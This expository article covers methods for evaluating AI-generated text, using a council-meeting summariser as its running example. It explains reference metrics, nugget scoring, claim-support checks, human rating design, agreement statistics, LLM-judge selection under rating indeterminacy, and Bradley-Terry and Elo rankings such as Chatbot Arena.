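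More references would narrow the gap, but as a text gets longer, the number of acceptable wordings soon exceeds what anyone could write. Three names for the council, four verbs for delaying, two nouns for the vote and a choice between "to" and "until" give 48 ways to state this one decision. A summary of ten equally flexible sentences would have about 65 quadrillion versions, even with the sentences in a fixed order.

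Some questions also have many correct answers that differ in meaning. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) used a set of biomedical questions with between 1 and 15 reference answers each. They also assembled 131 questions with many acceptable answers, including as many as 722 with distinct meanings for a single question. A handful of references may be enough for many of the biomedical questions, but would cover very few of the acceptable answers in the second set.

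An evaluator can compare meanings instead of listing more wordings. An early score, METEOR, gives credit for synonyms and for different forms of the same word. BERTScore, from 2019, uses a language model to turn each word in its context into a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. It measures recall by finding the most similar word in the response for each word in the reference, then averaging these similarities. It measures precision the same way, starting from each word in the response. BLEURT and COMET also learn from human ratings which differences matter. Yang and colleagues found that COMET has been the second most common automatic score in translation since 2022, behind BLEU.

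A score based on similarity gives "put off" credit for its closeness to "delayed", which removes much of the unfairness to paraphrases. But a response that gives the wrong month may still score well, because March and May occur in similar sentences. A summary about the bus route also still scores low against a reference about the budget, even if both are good.

### Scoring by content

Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown start from this last problem in *The Pyramid Method*, observing that summaries with different content can be equally good. Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the method in 2004. Several people summarise the same material, and an annotator breaks their summaries into content units, each a piece of information regardless of its wording. Each unit's weight is the number of people who included it. To score a new summary, the evaluator adds up the weights of the units it conveys and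 divides the total by the highest total possible with the same number of units.

Suppose four residents watch the council meeting and write summaries containing the five units below (the weights are invented). The tool then produces summaries A and B.

| Content unit | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the rezoning | 4 | ✓ | ✓ |
| The council amended the budget | 3 | ✓ | |
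| Speakers objected to the new bus route | 3 | | ✓ |
| The council awarded a drainage contract | 1 | ✓ | |
| The next hearing is on the 14th | 1 | | ✓ |
| **Total** | | **8** | **8** |

The best three units would earn 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so each summary scores 8 out of 10, although they share only the rezoning. B would have lost points on a word-overlap score that used A as the reference, because two thirds of B's content is not in A.

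The weights reflect what the four writers chose to mention, which may differ from what residents need. The drainage contract gets a weight of 1 even if half the city floods every spring, and it would get zero if the one resident who noticed it had not mentioned it. The penalty for invented content is also small. A unit that none of the writers mentioned has a weight of zero but still counts towards the length. Adding a fourth unit of this kind to A would lower its score to 8/11, or 73%, whether the unit was a harmless detail or a vote that never took place.

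Evaluators of AI search tools now use a similar method. Many of these tools rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests supported by the US standards agency NIST, has tested RAG systems since 2024. The method relies on nuggets, which TREC introduced in 2003. A nugget is a fact that an assessor can mark as present or absent in an answer. Assessors label a nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" otherwise.

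Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how the 2024 test used this method for answers of up to 400 words. For the question of how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, one vital nugget was that they exchanged slaves for firearms. The main score is strict:

score = vital nuggets that the answer fully contains / all vital nuggets

A partial match gets no credit, and wording doesn't matter. An assessor took about two and a half hours per question to write the list by hand, and about one hour to correct a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers also tried having GPT-4o do everything, from writing the list to matching it against the answers.

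Pradeep and colleagues tested whether the automatic version could replace people by ranking 45 submissions both ways and comparing the rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.887 against nuggets that people had edited and matched, which means that about 94% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties. It was 0.727 against nuggets that people had written from scratch, which means about 86% were. The second comparison used 20 questions rather than 36, which explains part of the drop.

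On single questions the agreement was much weaker, with an average τ between 0.36 and 0.54 depending on the comparison. A builder could use such a score to choose between two versions of a tool, but not to decide whether a particular summary is good enough to publish. When people edited the list and the model only did the matching, the average τ on single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Since one list can be used to score any number of answers, editing it seems a good use of an assessor's time.

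A model and human assessors can rank systems similarly but score them differently. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system's answers contained 39% of the vital nuggets when people did the matching, and 48% when a model matched the same answers against the same nuggets. The model gave higher scores than people did to all 20 submissions that both had scored. A year earlier, the model had been slightly stricter than the assessors.

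### Checking claims against the source

Nugget scores measure how much of the expected information an answer includes. An answer could contain every vital nugget along with made-up claims and still get full marks. To catch made-up claims, an evaluator can split the response into separate claims and check each against the source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports. FActScore, from 2023, does this for AI-written biographies, with Wikipedia as the source.

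The sentence "After an angry debate, the council approved the rezoning by five votes to four" makes three claims: that the debate was angry, that the council approved the rezoning, and that the vote was 5–4. The minutes support the last two. If the recording shows a calm debate, the sentence scores two out of three. The month in "until May" would also fail this check, because the checker looks for support in the minutes and gives no credit for resembling the right answer.

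The 2025 RAG test used a coarser version that scored whole sentences. Upadhyay and colleagues give a sentence 1 point if the cited document fully supports it, 0.5 if the document supports part of it, and 0 if it supports none of it. A true sentence can therefore score 0 if it cites the wrong document. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one fully supported, one partly supported, and one with no citation. The average score is 0.75 over the two citations but 0.5 over all three sentences. Reporting both numbers prevents a system from looking reliable by citing only its safest sentences.

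In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026), a model judging whether documents supported sentences agreed with people about four times in five. The sentences came from reports that AI systems had written from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. The evaluation needed 25,032 judgments, but because of an error in assigning the work, people made only 17,071, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini supplied the rest. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, the model had a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814. The organisers found similar agreement when they checked a small sample of the assessors' work themselves, so some of the mismatches may be human errors. A single verdict of "unsupported" is a reason to check the source, but it doesn't prove that the system invented the claim.

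Support alone is easy to maximise. "The council met on Tuesday" scores 100% and is useless. Lawrie and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the nuggets each report covered, counting a nugget only if the citations supported the sentence that contained it. They combined the two numbers with F1, the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × support × coverage / (support + coverage)

A report with 90% support and 30% coverage scores 45%, compared with an ordinary average of 60%. Assessors compared 24,399 sentences with the nuggets, the information they had listed as worth knowing, and only 9,485 of the sentences mentioned any. The others may still have been accurate.

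Neither number captures misleading emphasis. A summary could cover every nugget in one crowded sentence and then spend a paragraph on a councillor's parking fine. It could also say, "The mayor had lunch with the developer on Monday. On Tuesday the council approved the rezoning." Both sentences may be true and perfectly cited, but together they suggest a deal for which there is no evidence. Splitting the text into claims removes that suggestion, so someone who knows the meeting has to read the whole summary as a resident would to catch it.

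### When a reference helps, and when it punishes good answers

References work well where the right answer has a fixed form, such as a date, a name or a vote count. Even then, Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, notes that an exact comparison would reject "The capital is Madison" when the reference is "Madison". He suggests basing the check on the task where possible, for instance by accepting any number within a stated tolerance. Word overlap is a reasonable measure when the wording itself matters, as when the council tool has to reproduce the legal text of a motion. For summaries and explanations, a list of facts is usually a better reference than a finished text, since it leaves order and phrasing open.

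Comparing responses with a single complete reference answer is most likely to give good responses low scores when good answers can differ in content, when the system may write better than the reference's author, or when the task rewards rewording, such as explaining a legal motion in plain language. The average score isn't enough to detect this problem, because bad responses would also lower it. Scores can also be too high if the references have been on the internet, because the system may have memorised some of the text in training.

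The council tool's builder could start by reading the twenty summaries with the lowest scores. If people who watched the meetings find most of them acceptable, the problem is in the references. The builder could also ask a second person to summarise the same meetings, then score those summaries the same way as the tool's. If careful human summaries score no better than the tool's worst ones, the score can't be used to tell a bad summary from a good one that differs from the reference.

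The builder can also test a score on two altered copies of a good summary, one reworded throughout with its facts intact and one with a single date or vote count changed. The score should fall further for the copy with the false fact. If it falls further for the reworded copy, as BLEU does in the March and May example, the builder shouldn't use it to decide which version of the tool to release.

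## Collecting ratings from people who may reasonably disagree

A list of facts can show what a summary left out, but the builder has to ask people to find out whether residents would find it clear or useful. The builder must decide whom to ask, how many people rate each summary, and what they can enter on the form. Any of these decisions can change the result even if the summaries stay the same.

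### Who rates

The council tool's builder could ask for ratings from residents, experts such as city clerks, or crowd workers, whom companies hire online by the task. Residents know what they need from a summary, but those who missed the meeting can't see what it left out. Clerks can spot omissions, though they cost more and may care about procedure more than residents do. Crowd workers are cheap and quick to recruit, but most have no stake in the city.

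Different groups of raters can give unrelated ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analysed SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers largely agreed with each other, with one worker's ratings having a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the correlation between the crowd's average and the experts' average was below 0.08 on all four qualities. A language model's ratings of the same summaries had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's.

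The experts and the crowd seem to have responded to different things. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained between 18% and 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. The crowd's ratings depended more on which article was being summarized. This doesn't prove that the experts were right, or that expertise made the difference, because only the experts had a second round of rating, in which they could see each other's first scores. But ratings that don't vary with the version of a tool can't help a developer choose between two versions.

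Choosing raters by their declared expertise doesn't help much either. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested how well people can tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowd workers and 80.8% for a group of local students who spoke English as a second language. The platform had probably not made clear what it meant by expertise.

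The right kind of expertise also depends on the question. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave supportive conversations higher average ratings than trained experts did on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Experts should decide whether a reply follows a particular theory of empathic communication, but their training gives them less authority on whether an ordinary person would feel understood. For the council tool, it makes sense to have someone with the minutes and the recording check the requirements, and to ask residents whether the summary is clear and tells them what they want to know.

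### How many raters, and on what scale

If 60% of residents would call a summary acceptable, a random panel of five would still reject it by majority vote 32% of the time, and a panel of 25 would do so about 15% of the time. Using more raters per summary makes each verdict more consistent, but on a fixed budget, fewer summaries can be rated.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, studied this trade-off by simulation. They used real human ratings of material such as toxic comments, simulated two models labelling the same material, one worse than the other, and checked which designs reliably detected the difference. Few raters and many items generally worked best for finding out which model better matched the majority verdict. More than ten raters per item, rather than the usual one to five, were often needed to find out which model better matched the whole spread of opinion.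 A well-chosen design could work with about 1,000 ratings in total.

That estimate now looks optimistic for some purposes. The earlier simulations treated every rating as independent, but the same person usually rates many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. One of their datasets has toxicity ratings of comments in batches of 20, with the same people rating a whole batch. Modelling the batches raised the number of ratings needed to compare majority verdicts from 500 to 2,500. In another dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Comparing majority verdicts there took 5,000 ratings, 40 on each of 125 conversations. Comparing the spread of opinion could still work with 1,000, but only with 100 people rating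 each of ten conversations.

These figures come from models that label text, so they don't transfer directly to ratings of summaries. They also describe an easy case, in which the researchers had randomly altered 30% of the worse model's responses. Two versions of the council tool might differ much less. A thousand ratings of ten summaries may be enough for a statistical test, but ten meetings can hardly represent a year's meetings.

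The scale should fit the question. A yes or no is enough for a requirement, such as whether the summary reports every vote. A five-point scale can separate a passable summary from an excellent one, but raters use it differently. An average of 3 may mean that everyone chose 3, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. The midpoint is especially hard to interpret, because a rater may choose it for a mediocre summary, for one she can't judge, or for one she thinks deserves either a 2 or a 4.

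Instructions can reduce some of this variation. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), on evaluating healthcare chatbots, found that raters needed a detailed rubric, an explanation of the scale, and examples of good and vague explanations. The raters also found it quicker to compare two responses than to rate one alone, although the better response may still be unacceptable.

### Why raters disagree

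Suppose ten residents split evenly on whether a summary is complete. Some may not have read it carefully. The question may be ambiguous, since "complete" could refer to the votes or to everything people discussed. Or the residents may understand the question the same way but want different things. The ratings look the same in all three cases, but the builder should discard careless ratings, rewrite an ambiguous question, and report a real disagreement.

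Researchers usually test raters for carelessness by planting an item with an obvious answer. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) hired 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short AI-written hotel ads. One planted text promised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of workers passed the checks, even though passing earned a bonus. Company specialists reviewed a sample of the passages that workers had marked and found no error in slightly more than half. The problem was worse with longer hotel descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers marked as false whatever they couldn't quickly find there. A crowd worker with a four-hour recording would be more tempted to do the same.

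Raters can also check their own work. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, raters reviewed some of their labels alongside the other raters' choices and corrected the mistakes they saw. They also sorted the disagreements into errors, differences of perspective, effects of an earlier disagreement, and cases in which the other answers were also correct. This is laborious, so they reviewed only a small part of the data. There is also a risk that raters will "correct" an unpopular opinion.

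An ambiguous question should produce less disagreement once someone clarifies it. The builder can define "complete" for half of the raters and leave the other half with the old wording. If the first half agrees much more, the wording was a problem. Language models can help find wording that may need clarifying. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed much less with people, and with each other, on texts on which two human raters had disagreed. The study interprets this as a sign of ambiguity in the text or the instructions, but a conflict of values could also explain it, because different models might take different sides.

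People who really disagree should still disagree after clarification, but they may agree about what the response contains. *JudgeProfile* (2026) looked at 21 cases in which people had disagreed about which of two responses was better. Seven raters agreed on the overall winner only 57.6% of the time, but agreed 92.8% of the time when comparing the responses on particular attributes. They mostly saw the same qualities and weighed them differently. But a high average can hide disagreements about important attributes. When the study's AI judges picked different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

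*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed classification of such disagreements. It covers MultiPref, the collection in which four people judge each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people score both responses from 1 to 5. Leaving aside slight preferences, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers identified ten causes of disagreement from a sample of these pairs, and a pair can have more than one cause.

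| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
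| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Three of the researchers assigned the causes themselves, and they agreed only moderately. Two responses may differ in length even when raters disagreed for another reason, and some disagreements about errors probably arose because a rater missed the error. The most common causes also depend on the task. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes an earlier study that distinguished between sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement when people labelled offensive language.

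### What agreement statistics measure

Evaluators usually summarise disagreement in a single number. The share of cases in which raters agree is a poor choice, because people who answer at random also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters sort items into categories:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often raters would agree if each gave answers at random, in the same overall proportions as her actual answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

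Suppose two clerks each rate the same 100 summaries and agree on 86 of them (all figures are invented). If each accepts 50 and rejects 50, they would agree on half by chance, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72. Now suppose the tool improves and each clerk accepts 90 and rejects 10, but they still agree on 86. Chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.22. It falls because nearly all the summaries are now acceptable, which leaves the clerks few opportunities to agree on bad ones.

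Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and can handle missing ratings:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha can also account for how far apart two ratings are. One common version squares the difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts as sixteen times as much disagreement as a 4 against a 5. An alpha below zero means that raters disagree more than they would by chance.

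Careful raters can have a low alpha because the question is ambiguous or because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to preferences, and a weighted version of kappa was only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Attention checks don't guarantee a high alpha. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, had 468 crowd workers rate 900 responses. The study included attention checks and had the workers explain the problems they found, but alpha between one worker and the average of the others was still 0.32. Readers can't tell from that number alone how much of the disagreement came from haste and how much from opinion.

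One value for a whole dataset also hides where the disagreement lies. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined ratings of short messages in which programmers explain a change to their code. Six people had scored each message from 0 to 4. When they rated how well it described the change, all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages, and on nearly half of them the scores spanned at least two points. On another task, summaries of code with three raters each, all three ratings differed for at most 12% of the items. A builder should therefore look at how agreement varies from item to item. (Computing alpha only for the contested items tells less than it seems to, since choosing items because people disagreed about them guarantees a low value.)

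A high alpha can mislead too. Narayanan reports that in SummEval, the crowd workers' alpha was 0.49, higher than the experts' 0.41 in their first round. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in the second round, after they had seen each other's scores. They may have corrected real mistakes or deferred to one another, and either would raise alpha. Alpha measures how consistent raters are with one another, so it can be high even when they are all rating the wrong thing.

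### What a forced choice hides

In the examples so far, each rater has had to pick exactly one option, a format called forced choice. This causes a problem when a rater finds more than one option reasonable. For example, a resident may find a summary that omits the public comment acceptable as a record of decisions but unacceptable as an account of the meeting. If the instructions don't specify which purpose matters, both ratings are correct, a situation called rating indeterminacy.

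Suppose 100 residents rate that summary. Thirty think only "acceptable" is a reasonable rating, 20 think only "unacceptable" is, and 50 think both are. If the form allows only one rating, the result depends on which one those 50 choose.

| Residents' view | Number | If four fifths of the 50 choose "unacceptable" | If four fifths of the 50 choose "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "acceptable" is reasonable | 30 | 30 accept | 30 accept |
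| Both are reasonable | 50 | 10 accept, 40 reject | 40 accept, 10 reject |
| Only "unacceptable" is reasonable | 20 | 20 reject | 20 reject |
| **Recorded result** | **100** | **Rejected, 60 to 40** | **Accepted, 70 to 30** |

The residents hold the same views in both cases. An instruction such as "when in doubt, reject" could be enough to turn the second result into the first, and the builder would think the tool had become worse. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 60% or 70% more precisely.

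The reverse also happens. The same recorded 60–40 rejection could come from a city in which 60 people find the summary plainly unacceptable, 40 find it plainly acceptable, and nobody could accept both verdicts. That city has a real conflict, whereas half of the residents in the table could accept either verdict.

### From views to recorded ratings

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how reasonable disagreement among raters affects a common way of choosing an LLM judge, a language model that grades responses. Builders collect several human ratings per item, combine them into one "gold" label, and pick the model that agrees with those labels most often.

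Their model of how a view becomes a recorded rating begins with the options a person would endorse if she rated carefully. This is her stable response set, which in the example is "acceptable", "unacceptable" or both. Inattention may change it, for instance if she overlooks a reason to accept the summary. If the form then forces a choice, she picks one option from what remains. For each item, Guerdan and colleagues write

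O = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of people with each stable response set, E holds the probabilities that an error turns one set into another, F holds the probabilities of choosing each option from a given set, and O lists the shares that the form records. With the sets in the order "only acceptable", "only unacceptable", "both", the residents have θ = (0.30, 0.20, 0.50). If nobody makes an error and four fifths of the "both" group reject, the recorded share of acceptances is 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.40. If a tenth of the "both" group also overlooks the case for accepting, the "only unacceptable" share rises to 0.25, the "both" share falls to 0.45, and the recorded share of acceptances is 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.39. Errors and forced choices therefore distort the result separately, and removing careless raters corrects only the errors.

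The equation also shows why nobody can recover θ from O alone. With two options, O contains one independent number, because the shares add up to 1, while θ contains two, so infinitely many combinations of views fit the same recorded result. The model simplifies by assuming that, for a given item, everyone has the same error rates and the same habits when forced to choose.

The alternative is a response-set format, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. In the example, 80 residents would mark "acceptable" and 70 would mark "unacceptable". An evaluator can then compare a judge's share for each option with the human raters' share, for instance by summing the squared differences.

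Suppose two judges each rate the summary many times. Judge A endorses "accept" in 80% of its runs and "reject" in 70%, as the residents do, but when forced to choose it accepts in 70% of its runs. Judge B never endorses both options, accepting in 40% of its runs and rejecting in 60%. If 60% of residents reject the summary when forced to choose, B matches them perfectly and A seems to disagree, so the usual procedure would select B. But when response sets are compared, A's difference from the residents is zero and B's is (0.80 − 0.40)² + (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.17. If the builder wants to publish any summary that at least three quarters of residents could reasonably accept, A makes the right decision and B the wrong one.

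To see how much this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues ran experiments with 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, and nine commercial language models. They selected judges with standard measures of agreement, then tested how well the selected judges decided which responses to filter out and estimated how common a property was. Selection by forced-choice ratings produced judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by response sets. (The first version of the study, with the title *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported 34% for a single toxicity task with five models.)

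The 31% figure is a worst case, and on some tasks both methods selected the same judge. In one bad case, on the fluency of summaries, a standard measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimates. That choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The models in these experiments are now old, but the arithmetic behind the problem applies to any judge that resolves a forced choice differently from people.

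A more serious limitation is that the existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They varied the probability that a person who chose the negative option would also have endorsed the positive one, using the range they had measured across the AI judges, which was 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency task. When they set this probability below about 0.2 to 0.3 for people, the best forced-choice measure, which compares whole distributions of ratings, did almost as well as response sets. The experiments show that large errors are possible under plausible assumptions, but not how often real raters consider several options reasonable.

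### Keeping the disagreement, and what it costs

The easiest remedy is to add an option, such as "Either rating would be reasonable", and define it. In the example, the form would then record the full split of 30, 50 and 20. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this wherever possible. The option needs a definition because raters will also use a bare "maybe" for summaries they didn't finish reading. A five-point scale has 31 possible combinations of ratings, too many to list, so it is more practical to let raters mark several boxes.

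Response sets require more thought from raters, so they probably cost more to collect. Some raters also ignore the format. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), people could file a harmful conversation under several categories, but some acted as if they could choose only one. Including a test summary for which two ratings are clearly defensible would help identify raters who do this.

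A builder that already has forced-choice ratings can have people rate a small subset in both formats and use the result to correct the rest, instead of collecting everything again. In the example, 60 residents chose "unacceptable", and 40 of those, or two thirds, also considered "acceptable" reasonable. Adding two thirds of the 60 rejections to the 40 acceptances gives 80, the correct number of residents who consider "acceptable" reasonable. If 70 residents had chosen "acceptable" and 30 "unacceptable", the correction would add one third of the 30 rejections to the 70 acceptances, which also gives 80. In the experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, this method needed only 100 pairs of ratings to do almost as well as complete response sets. It works less well if people's rating habits differ between the subset and the rest, for instance because the subset contains only quiet meetings.

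Another remedy is to keep all the ratings instead of only the majority's. Schmidtová and colleagues did this with ratings of 120 hotel texts from an earlier study. Thirty people had judged each text, and 19 to 22 of those judgments remained after an attention check. The researchers then measured the share of raters who saw an error. This method requires more raters, since three people are too few to show a distribution. It also doesn't remove the distortion caused by forced choices, because the 60–40 and 70–30 splits are both complete distributions of the same residents' views.

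Reporting each group's ratings separately shows which groups disagree. Suppose 90% of drivers and 40% of bus passengers find the summaries useful (invented figures). A panel with four drivers for every passenger gives an average of 80%, and an evenly mixed panel gives 65%. Both averages hide the fact that most bus passengers don't find the summaries useful. But splitting 100 raters into five equal groups gives each group's percentage a standard error of up to 11 points. The builder also has to ask people for personal information, and may not ask about the characteristics that explain their disagreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters by how they agree with one another, which requires no personal information but leaves the evaluator to work out what the members of a group have in common.

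Groups of raters can disagree for reasons other than values. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes research in which conservative raters were less likely to flag slurs against Black people and more likely to label African American English as offensive. The second finding may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the dialect. Raters who misread a sentence need it explained, and reporting their group's ratings in a separate column would present the mistake as a point of view.

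### When one label is enough

The builder must eventually decide whether to publish a summary, and a distribution of ratings doesn't determine that. A single label makes the decision quick, consistent across summaries and easy to explain. It also lets the builder count failures and compare them from month to month. If 97 of 100 residents would accept a summary, recording the other three opinions adds little.

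The builder can keep the full ratings and use a rule set in advance to turn them into a label. For example, it might publish any summary that at least 75% of raters consider reasonable to accept. The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A dull summary does little harm, so a low threshold may be fine for clarity, while a summary of an eviction hearing may deserve a stricter one. The summary in the example, at 80%, could be published under the 75% rule but not under a 90% rule. Residents can see both the rule and the ratings, so they can argue about which rule is better.

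Votes of this kind are appropriate for judging clarity and emphasis but not facts. If nineteen raters accept a summary and the twentieth points to a line in the minutes that contradicts it, the builder should correct the summary.

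## Comparing responses in pairs and ranking systems

Residents who rate summaries from 1 to 5 each have to decide how good a summary must be to earn a given score. Suppose a strict resident gives two summaries a 2 and a 3, and a lenient one gives them a 4 and a 5. Their scores differ, but both think the second summary is better. In a pairwise comparison, a rater judges which of two responses is better or calls a tie, so these residents would give the same answer despite their difference in strictness. Pairwise comparisons can also pick up differences too small for the scale, such as a preference between two summaries that both deserve a 4.

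Comparing two responses doesn't show how good either one is. If two summaries both report a vote that never took place, one can still win for being clearer. A developer that only compares each new version of its tool with the previous one could see a long run of improvements without learning whether any version was fit to publish.

### From win rates to a ranking

Most rankings of AI systems use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each system a strength s, and assumes that a system's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined:

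P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A beats B 60% of the time, A is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as strong as B. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C. The model predicts that A would beat C in 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them. This is how a leaderboard can rank hundreds of systems without testing every pair.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess, on which s = 10^(R/400) and R is the rating:

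P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On the Elo scale, a win rate of p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points. A system that wins 60% of the time leads by about 70 points, and one that leads by 400 has ten-to-one odds of winning. Elo's system adjusts both players' ratings after each game, which suits people who improve with practice. A fixed version of an AI system doesn't improve, so a program can instead use all the votes at once to find the ratings that make the recorded results most probable.

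Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain that the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, therefore had to fix one model's rating at an arbitrary 1,114. A rating of 1,500 has meaning only relative to the other ratings, so if every system on a leaderboard improved equally, none of the ratings would change.

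### What ties and averages leave out

In an invented example, residents compare summaries of 200 meetings from versions A and B of the council tool. They prefer A 50 times and B 40 times, call both summaries good 90 times, and call both bad 20 times. The builder can leave out the 110 ties or count each one as half a win for A and half a win for B.

| Treatment of ties | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points | 95% interval for the win rate |
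|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50/90 = 56% | 39 | 45% to 66% |
| Counted as half a win | 105/200 = 52.5% | 17 | 48% to 57% |

Both intervals include 50%, so A may not be better. If A's true win rate excluding ties were 56%, the builder would need about 310 comparisons with a winner, or nearly 700 comparisons including ties, for the interval to exclude 50%.

Neither win rate shows that both summaries were good in 90 of the 200 cases, or how often A's summaries were acceptable. A's summary was acceptable in those 90 cases and unacceptable in the 20 where both were bad. In the remaining 90, residents said only which summary was better, so both could have been good or both bad. The share of A's summaries that are acceptable could be anywhere from 45% to 90%.

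In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ties made up 30% to 40% of the votes in three datasets from Chatbot Arena. Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues tested this approach by predicting each result from the votes before it. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the results to be predicted still included ties.

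Ties seem to depend more on the request than on the systems. They were 37% more likely for the easiest requests and 35% more likely for the most objective ones, but hardly more likely when two systems had similar ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged difficulty and objectivity on a sample of 3,000 votes. Leaving ties out may therefore be reasonable when estimating which system is stronger. Ties are still worth reporting when a builder is deciding whether the difference between two systems matters, preferably with "both good" and "both bad" as separate options.

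A win rate can also average over people who disagree. Suppose that after many more comparisons, A wins 55% of those without ties. Every resident might be nearly indifferent and choose A 55% of the time. Or half of the residents might choose A 90% of the time and the other half only 20% of the time, which also averages 55%. In the first case, the builder can release whichever version is cheaper. In the second, it should consider offering both. The builder could distinguish these cases by having each resident compare the two versions on two different meetings. About 50% of residents would choose the same version both times in the first case, and about 75% in the second.

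Differences in taste can make a single ranking impossible. Suppose a third of residents rank three versions A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model would give all three versions the same rating, although every resident has a clear favourite.

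### Arena in 2026

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project of the research group LMSYS, became a company called LMArena in 2025, and was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a request, sees responses from two unnamed systems, and votes. The site reveals the names only after the vote, because a model's description can shift people's ratings. The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), announced the release of 100,000 votes. By June 2026, according to Arena (2026), users had cast more than 82 million votes, over 10 million people were using the site each month, and annualized revenue had reached $100 million. The company sells evaluations to AI labs, among others, so it earns money from some of the companies it ranks.

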